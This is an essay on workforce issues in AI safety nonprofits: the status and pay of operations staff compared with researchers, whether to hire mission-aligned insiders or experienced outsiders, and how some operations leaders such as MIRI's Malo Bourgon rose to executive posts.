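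Recognition can also favor new projects over steady operations work. Amy Labenz, who had earlier helped repair the Singularity Institute, wrote *Appreciating Stable Support Roles at EA Orgs* (Labenz, 2024) after talking with someone she managed who kept asking for new projects. Both of them preferred that this person have a narrower job, but the person had absorbed the idea that good people in EA are always expanding their roles or starting something. Labenz pointed out that replacing a reliable person takes months of hiring, and the new person then needs months or years to reach the same level. She also recalled an earlier "props for ops" campaign to praise operations work, and took the conversation as a sign that the message needed repeating.

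Low status probably puts some people off. One expert told 80,000 Hours that good program managers were much harder to find than researchers because fewer candidates were interested. Status may not be the only reason, since someone who enjoys working on ideas all day may turn down a management job however prestigious it is. Several operations staff told Nathan that they missed academia or research.

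### What FAR.AI offers

Advertised salaries allow a more direct comparison. FAR.AI has published salary ranges for research jobs, including *Research Lead* (2026) and *Research Engineer*, and for jobs outside research, including *Business Operations Manager*, *Recruiter*, *People Operations Generalist* and *Senior Communications Manager*. A job site took down the *Business Operations Manager* advertisement at the end of April 2026.

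| Job at FAR.AI | Advertised salary | Midpoint |
|---|---|---|
| *Research Lead* | $170,000–270,000 | $220,000 |
| *Senior Communications Manager* | $125,000–175,000 | $150,000 |
| *Research Engineer* | $100,000–190,000 | $145,000 |
| *Business Operations Manager* | $105,000–145,000 | $125,000 |
| *Recruiter* | $110,000–140,000 | $125,000 |
| *People Operations Generalist* | $85,000–110,000 | $97,500 |

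The lowest salary for a research lead is $25,000 above the highest for a business operations manager, but the jobs aren't at the same level. A research lead sets a research agenda and builds a team to carry it out. The business operations manager starts with no staff and reports to a head of business operations, whose salary would be a fairer comparison.

A research engineer is a closer match for the business operations manager. The manager needs four to seven years of experience, and the engineer needs "significant" experience in software or machine learning. The engineer's pay range starts $5,000 lower and ends $45,000 higher, which puts its midpoint $20,000 higher. FAR.AI hires engineers in most countries and adjusts pay for location, so the low end may apply mainly to people in cheaper places. If so, the gap between an engineer and a manager who both live in Berkeley could be larger than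 $20,000.

FAR.AI's advertised salaries suggest that it pays researchers somewhat more than other staff with similar levels of experience, although the midpoint for the senior communications manager is slightly above the engineer's. Some of the advertisements are undated, and the people operations generalist's salary is probably out of date, because that advertisement gives FAR.AI's staff as more than 25, compared with more than 40 in the newest ones. The figures also come from a single employer, so they can't establish a pattern for the field.

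Advertised pay ranges also differ from what people earn. US charities report the pay of their officers and some of their best-paid employees in annual tax returns. Those returns would be a better source for comparing, say, a chief operating officer's pay with a research director's, though they contain little about junior staff.

A lower salary doesn't prove that operations staff earn less than they contribute. Leaders in the 2024 survey valued filling an average junior role, in either research or operations, at more than any salary in the table. If they were right, these organizations pay nearly everyone less than their work is worth, and operations staff are treated worse than researchers only if the gap between their pay and the value of their work is wider.

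### Competition from AI companies

The simplest explanation for higher research pay is that AI companies want to hire the same researchers. *Research Lead* tells candidates who need equity in a fast-growing startup that a for-profit lab may suit them better, a warning that does not appear in the advertisement for a business operations manager.

An operations manager may not give up much salary by choosing FAR.AI. *Business Operations Manager*, its job listing, offered $105,000 to $145,000. The same job site showed two other jobs with that title. FinalyticsAI, a company of 20 people in San Francisco, offered $110,000 to $150,000, and Samsara, which has 4,000 employees, offered $107,000 to $162,000 in Houston. Two listings are a tiny sample, the duties may differ, and companies often add shares to the salary. Still, the comparison suggests that a researcher may give up more pay than an operations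 manager by working at a nonprofit, despite earning more there.

This may be less true of senior staff. 80,000 Hours says that AI safety salaries have risen and are often good by nonprofit standards, but that people with experience of growing organizations might earn more elsewhere. Some organizations, particularly in AI safety, are now raising their offers, according to *Stewardship in EA's Most Important Era* (2026).

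Competition can explain a pay gap even if nobody looks down on operations. It is a weaker justification when an employer leaves a chief operating officer's post empty for months without trying a higher salary. In the *AMA*, one participant thought that paying operations staff substantially more would attract more and better people, up to a point. Their employer had received many strong applications, which they attributed partly to competitive pay and advertising outside EA. Another participant thought that once pay was roughly in line with pay at similar nonprofits and fair compared with colleagues' pay, candidates cared more about freedom and involvement in the wider organization.

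Staff who never threaten to leave may have particular trouble getting a raise, and they are also the least likely to ask for one. A commenter on *Appreciating Stable Support Roles at EA Orgs* argued that employers should base such people's pay on how hard they would be to replace, rather than on how much their output grew that year. Suppose a reliable operations manager earns $100,000, and a replacement would work at half speed for the first six months. The employer would pay $25,000 for work it didn't get. If the hiring round also took $12,000 of colleagues' time, replacing the manager would cost $37,000. A raise of $10,000 a year that kept the manager for three more years would cost $30,000.

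Commitment to the mission can weaken their position further. Nathan points out that people who care little about wealth or status will do useful work that most talented graduates would refuse. This benefits the organization but also gives it less reason to improve the job. A commenter on the brainstorm wondered whether low nonprofit salaries also help explain why overqualified people do routine tasks. If a committed employee costs less than an outside contractor, giving her the task seems to save money, even when her time would be better spent on something else.

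University centers have less freedom to respond to this. A university normally assigns each job a grade based on its duties, and each grade has a fixed pay band, often with yearly steps. The head of a center can't simply raise a project manager's salary by £20,000 to match a better offer, even if a donor would cover it. Researchers face fixed scales too, but a university post also gives them academic standing that helps them get their next job, while a project manager benefits much less from the university's name.

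### Little extra reward for leading

Weronika Zurek extends the complaint to leaders. In most companies, public offices and political parties, people compete for the top job because it brings more money, status and influence. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* argues that an AI safety researcher who becomes a leader often gains little of this and takes on much more risk and responsibility. Kidd similarly thinks research jobs often bring higher status, better pay, and better access to offices and advisors than founding an organization does.

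Zurek considers the objection that leaders earn more than operations staff, so the incentives work for someone rising through operations. She replies that few potential leaders are in that position, because the field mostly recruits people with research backgrounds. She believes that many current leaders are or used to be researchers. Her claim about pay is plausible but untested, because she hasn't counted these leaders and gives no salaries for executive directors.

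People in the field disagree more openly about status. Someone with long hiring experience, replying to Chris Clay's essay on the field's training programs, thought leadership and strategy roles probably had the highest status in AI safety. A commenter on Kidd's essay thought founding an organization was already prestigious if it seemed to be going well. Kidd lists eight successful founders who work in research-heavy roles, including Buck Shlegeris, Beth Barnes and Marius Hobbhahn. They have status, but it is hard to tell how much of it comes from leading and how much from research.

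FAR.AI's salaries fit this mixed picture. The research lead's range is $70,000 higher than the engineer's at the bottom and $80,000 higher at the top, so the organization seems to reward people for leading research. It is less clear whether leaders who no longer do research are rewarded in the same way.

Another critic of Kidd's essay defended the preference for researchers. The critic argued that a safety nonprofit has no market to correct it, so it depends on leaders who understand the problem themselves, and thought the best organizations had founders who wrote a lot and developed their own view of the problem. This is a serious argument for expecting an executive director to engage with the research, but a much weaker one for expecting the same of the person who runs finance.

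### Training places and the status loop

The gap is widest in training. Kairos and Constellation count about 20 research fellowships, with 2,000 to 2,500 fellows expected in 2026, and about seven programs for non-research work, with around 300. That is seven or eight research places for each non-research place. They roughly estimate that a few thousand people in the field do research and a few hundred do other work, so training places are split in about the same proportion as the existing workforce.

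They don't match current openings nearly as well. In Zurek's job-board data, research postings outnumber operations and management ones by only about three to two. Even allowing for the board's inflated operations tag, that is far below seven or eight to one.

Some operations jobs don't require a fellowship. An accountant or recruiter can train in any industry, while few employers outside the field teach AI safety research. The shortage of fellowship places matters most for soft operations, where people need context. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* explains that most newcomers get that context, meet people and show their commitment through fellowships. Because most fellowships select for research skill, a generalist's best route to a first job may be through personal connections.

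Clay argues that this arrangement reinforces itself, because each new group of fellows makes research look more like the proper way into the field. Fellowships choose people for their research ability, and those who get in are more likely to stay in the field. They then make up much of the pool when an organization needs a manager or advocate, so former researchers fill many of those jobs too. Newcomers see research fellowships as the recognized mark of success and apply in their thousands, while few write to organizations to offer other skills. Employers also treat a fellowship as evidence of commitment. In Clay's example, a researcher who became a research manager after MATS looks more committed than an experienced technology manager who has pledged to give away 10% of their income.

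He had spent about 30 hours on the subject and rated his confidence as medium or lower. In 2025, he knew of only three full-time fellowships for people outside research, and none accepted more than 2% of applicants. Those low acceptance rates suggest that many people want non-research careers despite the lower status.

The experienced hirer who replied to Clay would also have chosen the researcher in his example, having taught technical people to manage adequately but not thinking the other candidate could be taught enough to set research priorities. The choice wasn't based on status or commitment. If most employers reason this way, former researchers would keep getting those jobs even if the field admired managers more. But the hirer conceded that employers know what MATS is and what doing well there looks like, which makes a strong candidate with a less familiar background easier to overlook.

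Zurek argues that founders usually need credibility to get into an incubator or win a grant, and that they usually earn it through a research career. If so, the preference for researchers would carry over into new organizations.

Clay had heard from organizations that they were reluctant to take inexperienced operations staff. One of Clay's readers suggested that a novice who handles payments or contracts badly can harm the whole organization, while a novice researcher may only waste a mentor's time. That risk gives employers a reason not to train more operations beginners themselves, which leaves beginners with nowhere to show they can do the work. New programs for generalists are meant to fill this gap.

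## Outside managers or mission-aligned insiders: what interviews show

An AI safety organization that doesn't want to train a beginner can hire a manager from within the field, or one who learned the job in a company, a government or another kind of charity. Nearly everyone would like a senior manager to have both commitment to the mission and long professional experience, but they disagree about which an employer should give up when it can't get both. Much of that disagreement is about how quickly a manager can learn on the job what they lack.

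### The case for insiders

80,000 Hours has argued for insiders twice, in 2018 about EA organizations in general and in 2026 about AI safety ones. Its main argument is that operations staff make many decisions, not only about budgets, that depend on what the organization believes. Its 2026 example is a team that thinks the main beneficiaries of its work could be future digital minds, and so would probably make different decisions from an ordinary nonprofit. Senior managers also sometimes have to stand in for the leaders, with nobody there to correct a wrong guess.

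People who share the leaders' assumptions need less supervision. In the 2018 review by 80,000 Hours, Morgan Davis of Coefficient Giving said that good operations people constantly look for problems that affect everyone but that nobody is responsible for, and fix them. Managers can't write instructions for a problem nobody has noticed, so the employee has to judge alone whether it is worth fixing. Carrick Flynn, then at the Future of Humanity Institute, said that colleagues can't rely on the judgment of someone with different priorities without a lot of extra discussion. If an operations hire needs many of these discussions, they take up some of the research time the job is supposed to save.

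According to the 2018 review, staff less interested in EA were also much more likely to leave, though it gives no figures. When they left, they were more likely to leave the movement too, taking their training with them. Those who stayed were harder to promote, because leaders have to represent the organization's mission, and harder to move into other jobs that required commitment.

A commenter who had run AI Safety Australia and New Zealand thought the main issue was promotion. An employer can insist on hiring someone reasonably aligned who can understand its strategy, or it can hire someone less aligned and severely limit how far they can rise. The commenter thought this limit might suit an accountant who is happy to remain an accountant, but could create odd relationships elsewhere in a team. The commenter also saw a risk that another organization would later hire the accountant for an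 unsuitable job. The commenter had managed only a few part-time people, so this view rests more on reasoning than on experience.

The last argument for insiders is that context takes time to teach. Much of it is unwritten, and staff with urgent work are reluctant to spend hours on training. However, 80,000 Hours knows of organizations that run reading groups for new staff, send them to conferences or give them mentors. One expert would accept several years less management experience in a candidate who could clearly stand in for the leaders on questions such as how to budget if powerful AI may arrive soon. Many organizations have therefore trained and promoted their junior staff instead of hiring managers from outside.

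Even 80,000 Hours thinks some employers need less fit than others. It contrasts the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has a detailed worldview that affects all its work, with the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a policy research group with less of a house view. Some of the people it interviewed in 2018 thought fit mattered less than 80,000 Hours did, though all of them found it useful.

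### The case for outsiders

*Senior EA ops roles* makes the fullest argument for hiring outsiders. It was written by an anonymous manager with about nine years' experience who had led teams of more than 20. Employers had approached the manager many times about jobs such as chief operating officer and chief of staff, but the manager often chose not to apply. One of its arguments is that the EA movement has fewer proven senior operators than organizations that need them, and that anyone with a long record in operations almost certainly built it outside the movement.

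The manager also thinks outsiders are better at some of the work. They know how to build alliances with people who have never heard of EA, and they have seen more good and bad leaders. They can ask a wider network for advice, whereas leaders of EA organizations mostly consult each other about things like hiring. An outsider is also more likely to question an assumption that the whole leadership shares, which matters most in organizations that get little feedback on whether their work is succeeding. The manager supports this with general research on diverse teams, not with cases from EA, and would benefit if employers agreed.

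The manager said that employers put such candidates off. Some advertisements for senior posts seemed to offer whatever tasks the existing leaders disliked. Someone hiring for one post more or less said that the new hire would be left out of the biggest strategic decisions because the candidate wasn't technical. The manager had also heard of a final round in which a committed member of EA was considered the "wildcard" because they had never worked at an EA organization.

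A commenter involved in hiring for senior operations roles doubted that outsiders could help much with high-level strategy. The commenter was weighing questions such as whether to hire junior or senior researchers and whether to encourage weekend work. The manager replied that most workplaces face these questions, and that people who have seen several have better intuitions about them.

Another reader suggested reconciling them by drawing on two people who each respect what the other knows. Whether weekend work is worthwhile depends partly on what the organization is trying to achieve, which an insider will understand better. But someone also has to predict how weekend work will affect the team, and its effects on a culture can be so gradual that people learn them only by having watched them happen. The suggestion seems right for decisions that a leadership team makes together, but it doesn't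 help a chief of staff who has to decide something alone.

The two sides also differ less on culture than they seem to. The skeptical commenter had argued for hiring senior operations staff who had read relatively little of LessWrong, the discussion forum where much of the field's vocabulary began. One person at Rethink Priorities, who was only indirectly involved in its operations hiring, said that finding senior people who also shared its long-term concerns had gone much more smoothly than expected, so some employers may be able to hire people with both.

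### Two rounds of interviews in 2026

Uladzislau Linnik and Enisa Ismaili interviewed people on both sides of the hiring process. Linnik had built up operations at architecture and IT consulting firms, and Ismaili had worked in technology leadership. Both were trying to enter AI safety.

For the first round, Linnik and Ismaili contacted about 20 organizations and published after seven interviews and one written response. These came from seven people, because one person was interviewed twice. All were senior staff who led operations, finance or hiring, mostly at governance and field-building organizations. Linnik and Ismaili asked them how they found candidates and judged fit, which roles were hardest to fill, and what didn't transfer from other sectors. They then grouped the answers by theme, using AI for a first pass and checking the results by hand.

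The second round had 25 interviews. Eighteen were with professionals who were already in the field or trying to enter it, and who averaged 15 years' experience in areas such as law, government and technology. The other seven were with organization leaders and people who work on matching or developing talent.

Most of the 18 professionals came through outreach that followed the first article, so people with frustrating experiences were probably more likely to take part. Linnik and Ismaili also didn't separate those who had found jobs from those still looking. They had originally wanted to create a fellowship for generalists, which gave them a reason to find a gap. They tried to offset this by not discussing solutions in most of the conversations. They call the first round's findings directional. Both rounds are better evidence of what can happen in hiring than of how often it happens.

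Several hirers in the first round thought a competent senior professional could learn enough about AI safety for most non-research jobs within weeks, while professional judgment and outside relationships take years or even decades to develop. One organization had hired a senior person with no AI safety experience to work with outside institutions. This person reportedly learned enough in weeks and made the organization much more effective.

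The interviews also give examples of what organizations lack when few of their staff have worked elsewhere. One participant joined a six-year-old organization that had no record of how it had made its decisions, and had to track down former staff to reconstruct them. Another ran informal sessions for colleagues on managing people and writing standard procedures. This participant thought the sessions could be very valuable but met a lot of friction.

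The commenter who raised the promotion problem strongly doubted that anyone can learn the context in weeks without a lot of individual mentoring, and suspected that hirers who think this is possible have low standards. People in the field have very different views of how AI will develop, and a newcomer who reduces each view to a few bullet points wrongly thinks they understand it.

Both estimates could be right if they describe different jobs. Someone can probably learn the main arguments and organizations in a few weeks, which may be enough to represent a group to a government department. Learning to predict how a particular director would weigh a risky partnership could easily take a year. The hirers' estimate is hard to check because Linnik and Ismaili report no measure of what the newcomers knew.

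Waiting for a candidate who already has context also takes time. Many of the senior operations searches that Sam Smith examined in July 2026 had lasted at least four months. If a strong outsider needs two months to learn the job's context, an employer that waits four months for an insider loses more time than it saves. Teaching the outsider and running the search both take colleagues' time.

The hirers disagreed most clearly about research managers. One argued that even a strong project manager would struggle without knowledge close to the research, while another thought that seniority mattered more and that the manager would learn the rest in weeks. Their organizations may use the title for different jobs. A research manager who gives feedback on draft papers needs to follow the argument, while one who mainly keeps a fellow on schedule can leave most of that to the mentor.

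Hiring insiders also caused problems. Some researchers had become managers out of duty, although the work didn't suit them, and were learning to manage people from courses and AI tools. At one organization, people without an operations background ran operations and made decisions as researchers would. Others had to correct their work and train them.

The participant with the most direct hiring experience said that the best predictor for operations hires was previous work at a nonprofit, ahead of experience in AI safety or business. Someone who has run operations at a hospice or an aid charity already knows about grant cycles and charity law, and has chosen to work for a mission before. This is one person's judgment, but many more candidates have nonprofit experience than AI safety experience.

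### How employers screen candidates

Four participants in the first round said they hired most often through personal connections, and all but one of the others implied the same. Senior hiring depends on these connections most. In a comment on *Why experienced professionals fail to land high-impact roles*, Conor Barnes of 80,000 Hours estimated that more than 80% of senior hires in the movement happen without a public posting, compared with about 20% of junior hires.

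Referrals help employers find highly skilled people when it is hard to ask for them in a job ad. Ben West, who was hiring generalists, described this problem in the discussion under *Experience of a 'generalist' transitioning into AI safety in 2026* (Marais, 2026). He said that putting "senior" in the job title suggests years of service and could deter talented young people, while asking for a "highly skilled generalist" mostly tests applicants' confidence. People he knows well understand what he means and can recommend someone, but relying on them means he doesn't hire from outside his circle.

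Referrals can also hide a shortage from the employers who use them. One small research organization told Linnik and Ismaili that operations hiring was no longer among its main problems, because a referral had filled its last vacancy. An employer with fewer contacts might still have trouble hiring.

Outsiders who get an interview may fail it because the interviewer mistakes unfamiliarity with the field for low commitment. Interviewers can also make the opposite mistake, because a candidate can learn the usual phrases without caring much about AI risk. In the second round, five people on the hiring side described questions about values that instead measured whether candidates had attended the right events, joined the right programs or learned the vocabulary.

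The vocabulary is extensive. *Why experienced professionals fail to land high-impact roles* lists more than 20 concepts, along with books, prominent people and the movement's best-known opponents. David Kristoffersson, a hiring manager at a small AI safety and governance group, replied that he cares whether candidates take AI risk seriously and have thought about it. He wants them to understand that AI could develop fast, but doesn't mind if they have never heard the term "takeoff speed". He warned that he might be in a minority.

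Hirers in the first round also disagreed about what to look for first. Some chose commitment because they can teach context later. Others chose professional skill, reasoning that anyone who applies at these salaries has already shown some commitment. A good outsider could therefore pass the first screen at one organization and fail it at another without learning why.

Some outsiders face assumptions about their previous work or their age. A public health worker with more than 20 years' experience said several people had told her that former government employees were too rigid for AI safety. She replied that public health staff constantly make decisions without enough information. Geoffrey Miller, another commenter on *Why experienced professionals fail to land high-impact roles*, had often encountered bias against older people in EA. Patrick Gruban, who had just turned 50, hadn't, and found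 people receptive to his ideas if he was open to theirs.

Hirers agreed most about work tests, which they relied on for operations jobs whatever they thought about mission alignment. A test lets outsiders show their ability without a referral, and it can reveal that a strong CV is misleading. One organization found that candidates with impressive operations résumés did surprisingly badly in work trials, while someone with a less obviously relevant background did very well by prioritizing sensibly, being thorough and using independent judgment.

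A test helps only if it resembles the job, and one interviewee described a test of different skills from those in the job description. Long tests also exclude people. Candidates with jobs and families may not be able to travel for a trial that lasts several days. For a job managing a small team, one senior professional went through eight stages over eight months, including two work tests totaling eight hours, several interviews with leaders and a work trial. This was more than the person would expect for a higher-level job in another industry.

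Seven of the experienced entrants thought employers were too cautious, and some hirers said they would rather leave a post empty than risk a bad hire. A commenter who had worked in regulated finance said that firms there accept some bad hires as a normal part of business and worry more about leaving jobs unfilled. A large bank can survive a poor manager more easily than a team of ten can, so some extra caution is reasonable. Eight months of such caution is harder to justify, especially if the organization believes it has only a few years to influence AI.

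### Entering in mid-career

Marais, a freelance web designer, decided in late 2025 to move into AI safety. As a volunteer, she led the redesign of one organization's events page and rebuilt another's whole website. She also took courses, went to a conference and got career advice, while continuing commercial work to pay her bills. After about six months she had promising leads but no confirmed paid contract.

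People often advised Marais to write publicly about AI safety to show her commitment. Several hiring managers have told 80,000 Hours that they find it easier to advance candidates who have done this. Marais doubted it was a good use of time for an operations specialist. West, who hires such people, agreed and thought candidates should show success in the work they want to do. He admitted that this is difficult for generalists, and that writing about recruiting might be one of the better ways for a recruiter to show success.

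In the same discussion, a communications professional who wanted to work in the field questioned whether generalists could be so scarce if they had to do months of unpaid work to get a job. Part of the answer is that employers find few candidates with the context they want, and unpaid work is one way for outsiders to gain it.

Of the 18 experienced professionals in the second round, at least three had left stable, well-paid jobs. For seven, continuing no longer seemed sustainable. Five had started their own projects, such as consultancies, after months of seeking jobs through the usual routes. Only three mentioned getting a career grant or a paid fellowship. One of Marais's readers worried that the field was selecting people who could afford a long period of uncertainty. Marais thought that might be partly appropriate in a field that depends on a small pool of donors, but savings are a poor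 measure of whether someone can run an organization.

Some outside managers do find jobs in AI safety. *15 Unconventional Ways I Used My Generalist Background* is by someone who ran a school in Abu Dhabi for ten years and later found a full-time job in the field after about a year of trying. One of the fifteen ways was to offer weekly mentoring sessions to the director of an AI safety organization, drawing on experience of leading people. The school principal could offer something useful before knowing the field well, and could also learn about it in the meetings.

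Short contracts could do the same for more people. Several hiring managers told 80,000 Hours that contracting was an underused, low-risk option. A reader of Marais's essay suggested hiring someone briefly to streamline recruitment or review legal templates, so that the organization gets something useful even if the person doesn't stay. A contract also lets an employer see how quickly an outsider learns, instead of guessing from an interview. Contracting suits freelancers better than people who would have to resign from a permanent job.

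Two residents in the Berkeley program described in *What 27 AI safety generalists are building this summer* are running Lateral Workshop, a fully funded three-day introduction for experienced professionals. It suits people who can't leave work for long, but three days is only enough to meet people and learn the main arguments, not how a director thinks.

### An accountant, a program lead and a chief operating officer

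In 2018, 80,000 Hours wrote that outsiders are easier to hire for work with clear steps that a manager can check, and for positions with little influence on the culture, such as remote or temporary ones. It said large, established organizations can also hire outsiders more easily, because they have more managers and a culture that one new person won't change much.

An accountant's job meets the first condition almost completely. *Hiring non-EA talent* argues that the tax authorities care about an accountant's qualification, not mission alignment. Kairos and Constellation, who strongly favor context for most non-research jobs, agree in *AI safety's biggest talent gap isn't researchers* (2026) that experienced professionals without that context are usually suitable for finance, legal and HR work. The accountant doesn't need to decide how much financial risk the organization should take, because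 the director or head of operations can do that.

The case for insiders is much stronger when the role is a program lead who chooses fellows or mentors. Kairos and Constellation argue that such a person needs their own view of the field to notice opportunities that an outsider would miss. A commenter who ran mostly educational programs had struggled with outside hires for this reason. The commenter's team found many of its best people by watching which volunteers got things done, and eventually set up volunteer days to find more. But an outsider might be better at leading a program for government officials, since a former official would know what participants need and have more credibility with them. A colleague who knows AI safety could check the curriculum.

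The chief operating officer is the hardest case, because the job needs both context and management experience, in proportions that depend on the organization's size. In a team of ten, the chief operating officer is often the director's only senior colleague and has to stand in for the director, so context is very valuable, and the systems are still simple enough for a capable insider to learn. At 80 people, several other senior staff can supply context, and few insiders have run an organization that large. Experience should therefore count for more as an organization grows, provided the other leaders share strategic decisions with the newcomer.

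An organization that wants to grow from 10 to 80 people within a few years needs someone who suits both stages. It could promote an insider and pay for an experienced adviser, or hire an experienced manager and add a chief of staff who knows the field. *Why experienced professionals fail to land high-impact roles* recommends a similar pairing for new projects, between experienced newcomers and younger people with context. Either arrangement costs an extra salary or fee, but may be easier than finding one person with both management experience and knowledge of the field.

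### Which managers perform better

Those who favor insiders expect managers without context to make worse decisions about the mission, while those who favor outsiders expect committed people without professional experience to run the organization less well. Nobody has tested either prediction systematically in AI safety. Linnik and Ismaili asked how people get hired and what hirers think of them, but didn't compare how insiders and outsiders later performed.

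The closest thing to a test involves the charity Effective Ventures. Someone who wanted it to hire more experts from outside EA listed all the major problems they knew it had faced and noted whether such experts had helped. To their dismay, outsiders had done better than insiders in some cases and worse in about as many. A second person did a similar exercise and also got mixed results, with stark examples in both directions.

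Neither has published the list, so nobody else can check how they judged each case. The result is more believable because the first person had hoped for a different one. But another commenter pointed out that an expert who arrives after a problem has developed must work within systems that insiders built. Mixed results in a crisis are weak evidence about what the same expert would have achieved if the charity had hired them before the crisis.

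## Careers that led from operations to executive posts

Some people who join an AI safety organization to run its payroll or events later lead one, but nobody knows how often. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* lists the topics that most need published data, and one of them is how non-researchers come to lead nonprofits. Enough is public about a few careers to trace them from job to job. The best documented is Malo Bourgon's at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI).

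### Malo Bourgon at MIRI

Malo Bourgon joined MIRI in 2012, shortly after finishing a master's degree in engineering. According to MIRI's *Malo Bourgon*, he was a program management analyst, then chief operating officer, then chief executive.

When MIRI made Bourgon COO, around 2016, executive director Nate Soares wrote that as an analyst he had put together nearly every system and piece of software the institute used, either alone or with his university friend Alex Vermeer. He had also coordinated MIRI's first research workshops, set up its recruitment process, and created the immigration procedure that let it hire researchers from overseas. In 2014 he led its part in a 24-hour online fundraiser, which brought in $171,575 in donations and prizes. At least $61,330 of that came from outside the usual donors.

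As COO, Bourgon supervised the operations team and managed the finances, events and internal systems. He also helped Soares with strategy. By then he had begun representing MIRI in meetings with philanthropic organizations, government agencies and AI companies.

In June 2023, after a trial that began in February, MIRI formally made Bourgon chief executive and Soares president. Soares called this "in large part an enshrinement of the status quo", since Bourgon had run the institute day to day for many years while he concentrated on research and high-level strategy. During the pandemic, for example, Bourgon acquired a rural residence for staff who wanted to avoid cities, and got it running smoothly.

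Soares's phrase was not quite literal. MIRI also said that Bourgon was taking on a lot more decision-making authority. Bourgon agreed that he had gradually taken over much of what a chief executive normally does, but said that Soares had definitely still been in charge and had influenced the institute's culture. Morale had been low, and Bourgon thought he was better suited to some parts of leading people.

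MIRI was also moving toward communications and policy. Soares had seen few hopeful paths in recent years, but growing public awareness of AI had opened up social and political possibilities, and he thought Bourgon was better placed to pursue them. The change in strategy perhaps also meant that MIRI had less need of a researcher as its chief executive.

Two of Bourgon's colleagues were promoted with him. Vermeer, who had been running the operations team for some time, became COO. Jimmy Rintjema, who had joined in 2015 and gradually taken over HR and finances, became chief financial officer. This probably made Bourgon easier to promote, because nobody had to learn his old job. A 2026 version of MIRI's *Team* page still lists all three in these posts.

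Bourgon is not on MIRI's board, so his title is chief executive rather than executive director (MIRI prefers to reserve the word "director" for board members). Soares and co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky are on the board, so two of the people with the most influence on MIRI's direction also oversee him. In 2023 the board gave Bourgon, Soares and Yudkowsky separate budgets for technical research because they disagreed about which directions were promising. This let Bourgon fund research on his own judgment, which few people who start in operations get to do.

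MIRI's announcements are good evidence of who took over which work but weak evidence of how well they did it, because an employer announcing a promotion has no reason to mention the candidate's failings.

### Promotions at three other organizations

Dušan Nešić rose more quickly to the top of a smaller organization, PIBBSS, though he shared the post. PIBBSS runs fellowships and supports AI safety research, mostly in more theoretical directions. Ammann (2024), in *New Executive Team & Board*, announced that she was stepping down as director to join a program at ARIA, a British government research funder. She had co-founded PIBBSS and led it since 2021. Her successors were Nešić, who had led its operations for about two years, and Lucas Teixeira, who had been its research manager for a little over eight months.

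Ammann wrote that Nešić would continue to be in charge of all operational matters, while Teixeira would lead the research. Nešić's area of work therefore changed less than his position, since he now answered only to a new board, which Ammann joined. In a comment listed on his forum profile, *Dušan D. Nešić (Dushan)*, he answers a question about donations on behalf of PIBBSS, gives its runway as about six months and invites large funders to get in touch, which in many nonprofits would be the executive director's job. Before he arrived, he had already taught finance and economics, worked as a consultant and developed charities in China.

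The Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (BERI) promoted its deputy director, Elizabeth Cooper, who was executive director by 2026. *BERI is Hiring* (Cooper, 2024) describes her time as deputy. Her predecessor, Sawyer Bernath, had a similar background, having worked as a production manager before he led BERI from 2019 to 2024, according to FAR.AI's profile *Sawyer Bernath*. BERI is a special case, though, because it offers its clients operations support, and a researcher would be an odd choice to run it.

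Julie Guirado, executive director of the Center for Humane Technology, which works on the harms of social media and AI, was previously its COO. Before joining, she led finance and operations teams at nonprofits and companies, according to the Center's *Julie Guirado*. Like Nešić, she gained professional experience elsewhere and then worked inside the organization before leading it. Of the four, only Bourgon seems to have gained nearly all of that experience at one organization.

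### Doing the work before getting the title

In these careers, responsibility tended to grow before formal authority did, often starting with problems that were nobody's job. No researcher at MIRI was going to design an immigration procedure, so Bourgon did, and the institute could then hire people it otherwise couldn't have. Someone who fixes enough of these problems learns how the whole organization works, and colleagues begin to bring them more.

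Control of money and hiring matters more to a career than running an office well. A person who prepares the budget knows before most colleagues which projects the organization can afford, and has to discuss them with the leader. Similarly, deciding what kind of person to hire means deciding what the organization will do next. This work may also bring an operations lead to the board's attention. BERI's deputy director reports to the board every quarter, so its members can form their own opinion of a possible successor.

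The person then begins to stand in for the leader, as Bourgon did in outside meetings. Some employers now make this part of a job from the start. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), for example, expects its chief of staff to represent the president inside and outside the organization. Standing in lets others see whether they would accept the deputy's decisions. It also gives the deputy practice with funders and officials, whom someone who only runs internal systems might never meet.

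An operations lead can take on more work whenever it is available, but formal authority comes last, and its timing depends heavily on when the top post opens. Bourgon waited about 11 years after joining, roughly seven of them as COO. Nešić waited about two, because the post opened when Ammann got another job.

*BERI is currently hiring for two roles* describes BERI's next deputy director post as an "explicit succession position" with a scope that a larger organization would divide among five or six people. BERI offers a salary of $110,000 to $150,000 and asks for at least four years of relevant experience. It expects the new deputy to be able to run the organization independently within one to two years.

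The advertisement also estimates how the deputy will divide their time by the end of the first year:

- 35% on direct support for research groups, such as hiring rounds and payments
- 25% on general management, including strategic planning and preparing board meetings
- 15% on finance
- 10% on external communications
- 5% on professional development
- 10% on everything else, including HR, legal coordination, travel, special projects and fundraising

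This would prepare a deputy well to run BERI's services, but would give them less practice at fundraising. Fundraising is one of the deputy's advertised responsibilities, yet it shares a tenth of their time with several other tasks. A deputy who wants to take over should probably ask for more of that work early on.

### Who leads ten organizations

These promotions don't show how common the route is, and co-founders lead several other organizations. The chief executive of MATS is a co-founder with a research background. Co-founders also lead FAR.AI, according to *Meet the people behind FAR.AI*, and Kairos, according to the forum profile of its co-director Topaz. Two co-founders head Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, according to a staff list on its *Stuart Russell* page.

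The other two heads in the table had careers elsewhere first. In June 2026 CAIS appointed a former leader at the AI company xAI as its president. Jenny Marron served at the White House National Security Council and the State Department, then ran IAPS's policy work before becoming its director, according to the institute's *The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy Appoints Jenny Marron*.

| Organization | Head | Route to the post |
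|---|---|---|
| MIRI | Malo Bourgon, chief executive | Operations |
| BERI | Elizabeth Cooper, executive director | Operations |
| Center for Humane Technology | Julie Guirado, executive director | Operations |
| MATS | Ryan Kidd, chief executive | Founder, earlier a researcher |
| FAR.AI | Adam Gleave, chief executive | Founder |
| Kairos | Topaz, co-director | Founder |
| ARI | Brad Carson, president, and Eric Gastfriend, executive director | Founders |
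| Center for Human-Compatible AI | Stuart Russell, director | Research |
| CAIS | Devin Kim, president | Outside executive |
| IAPS | Jenny Marron, executive director | Government and policy |

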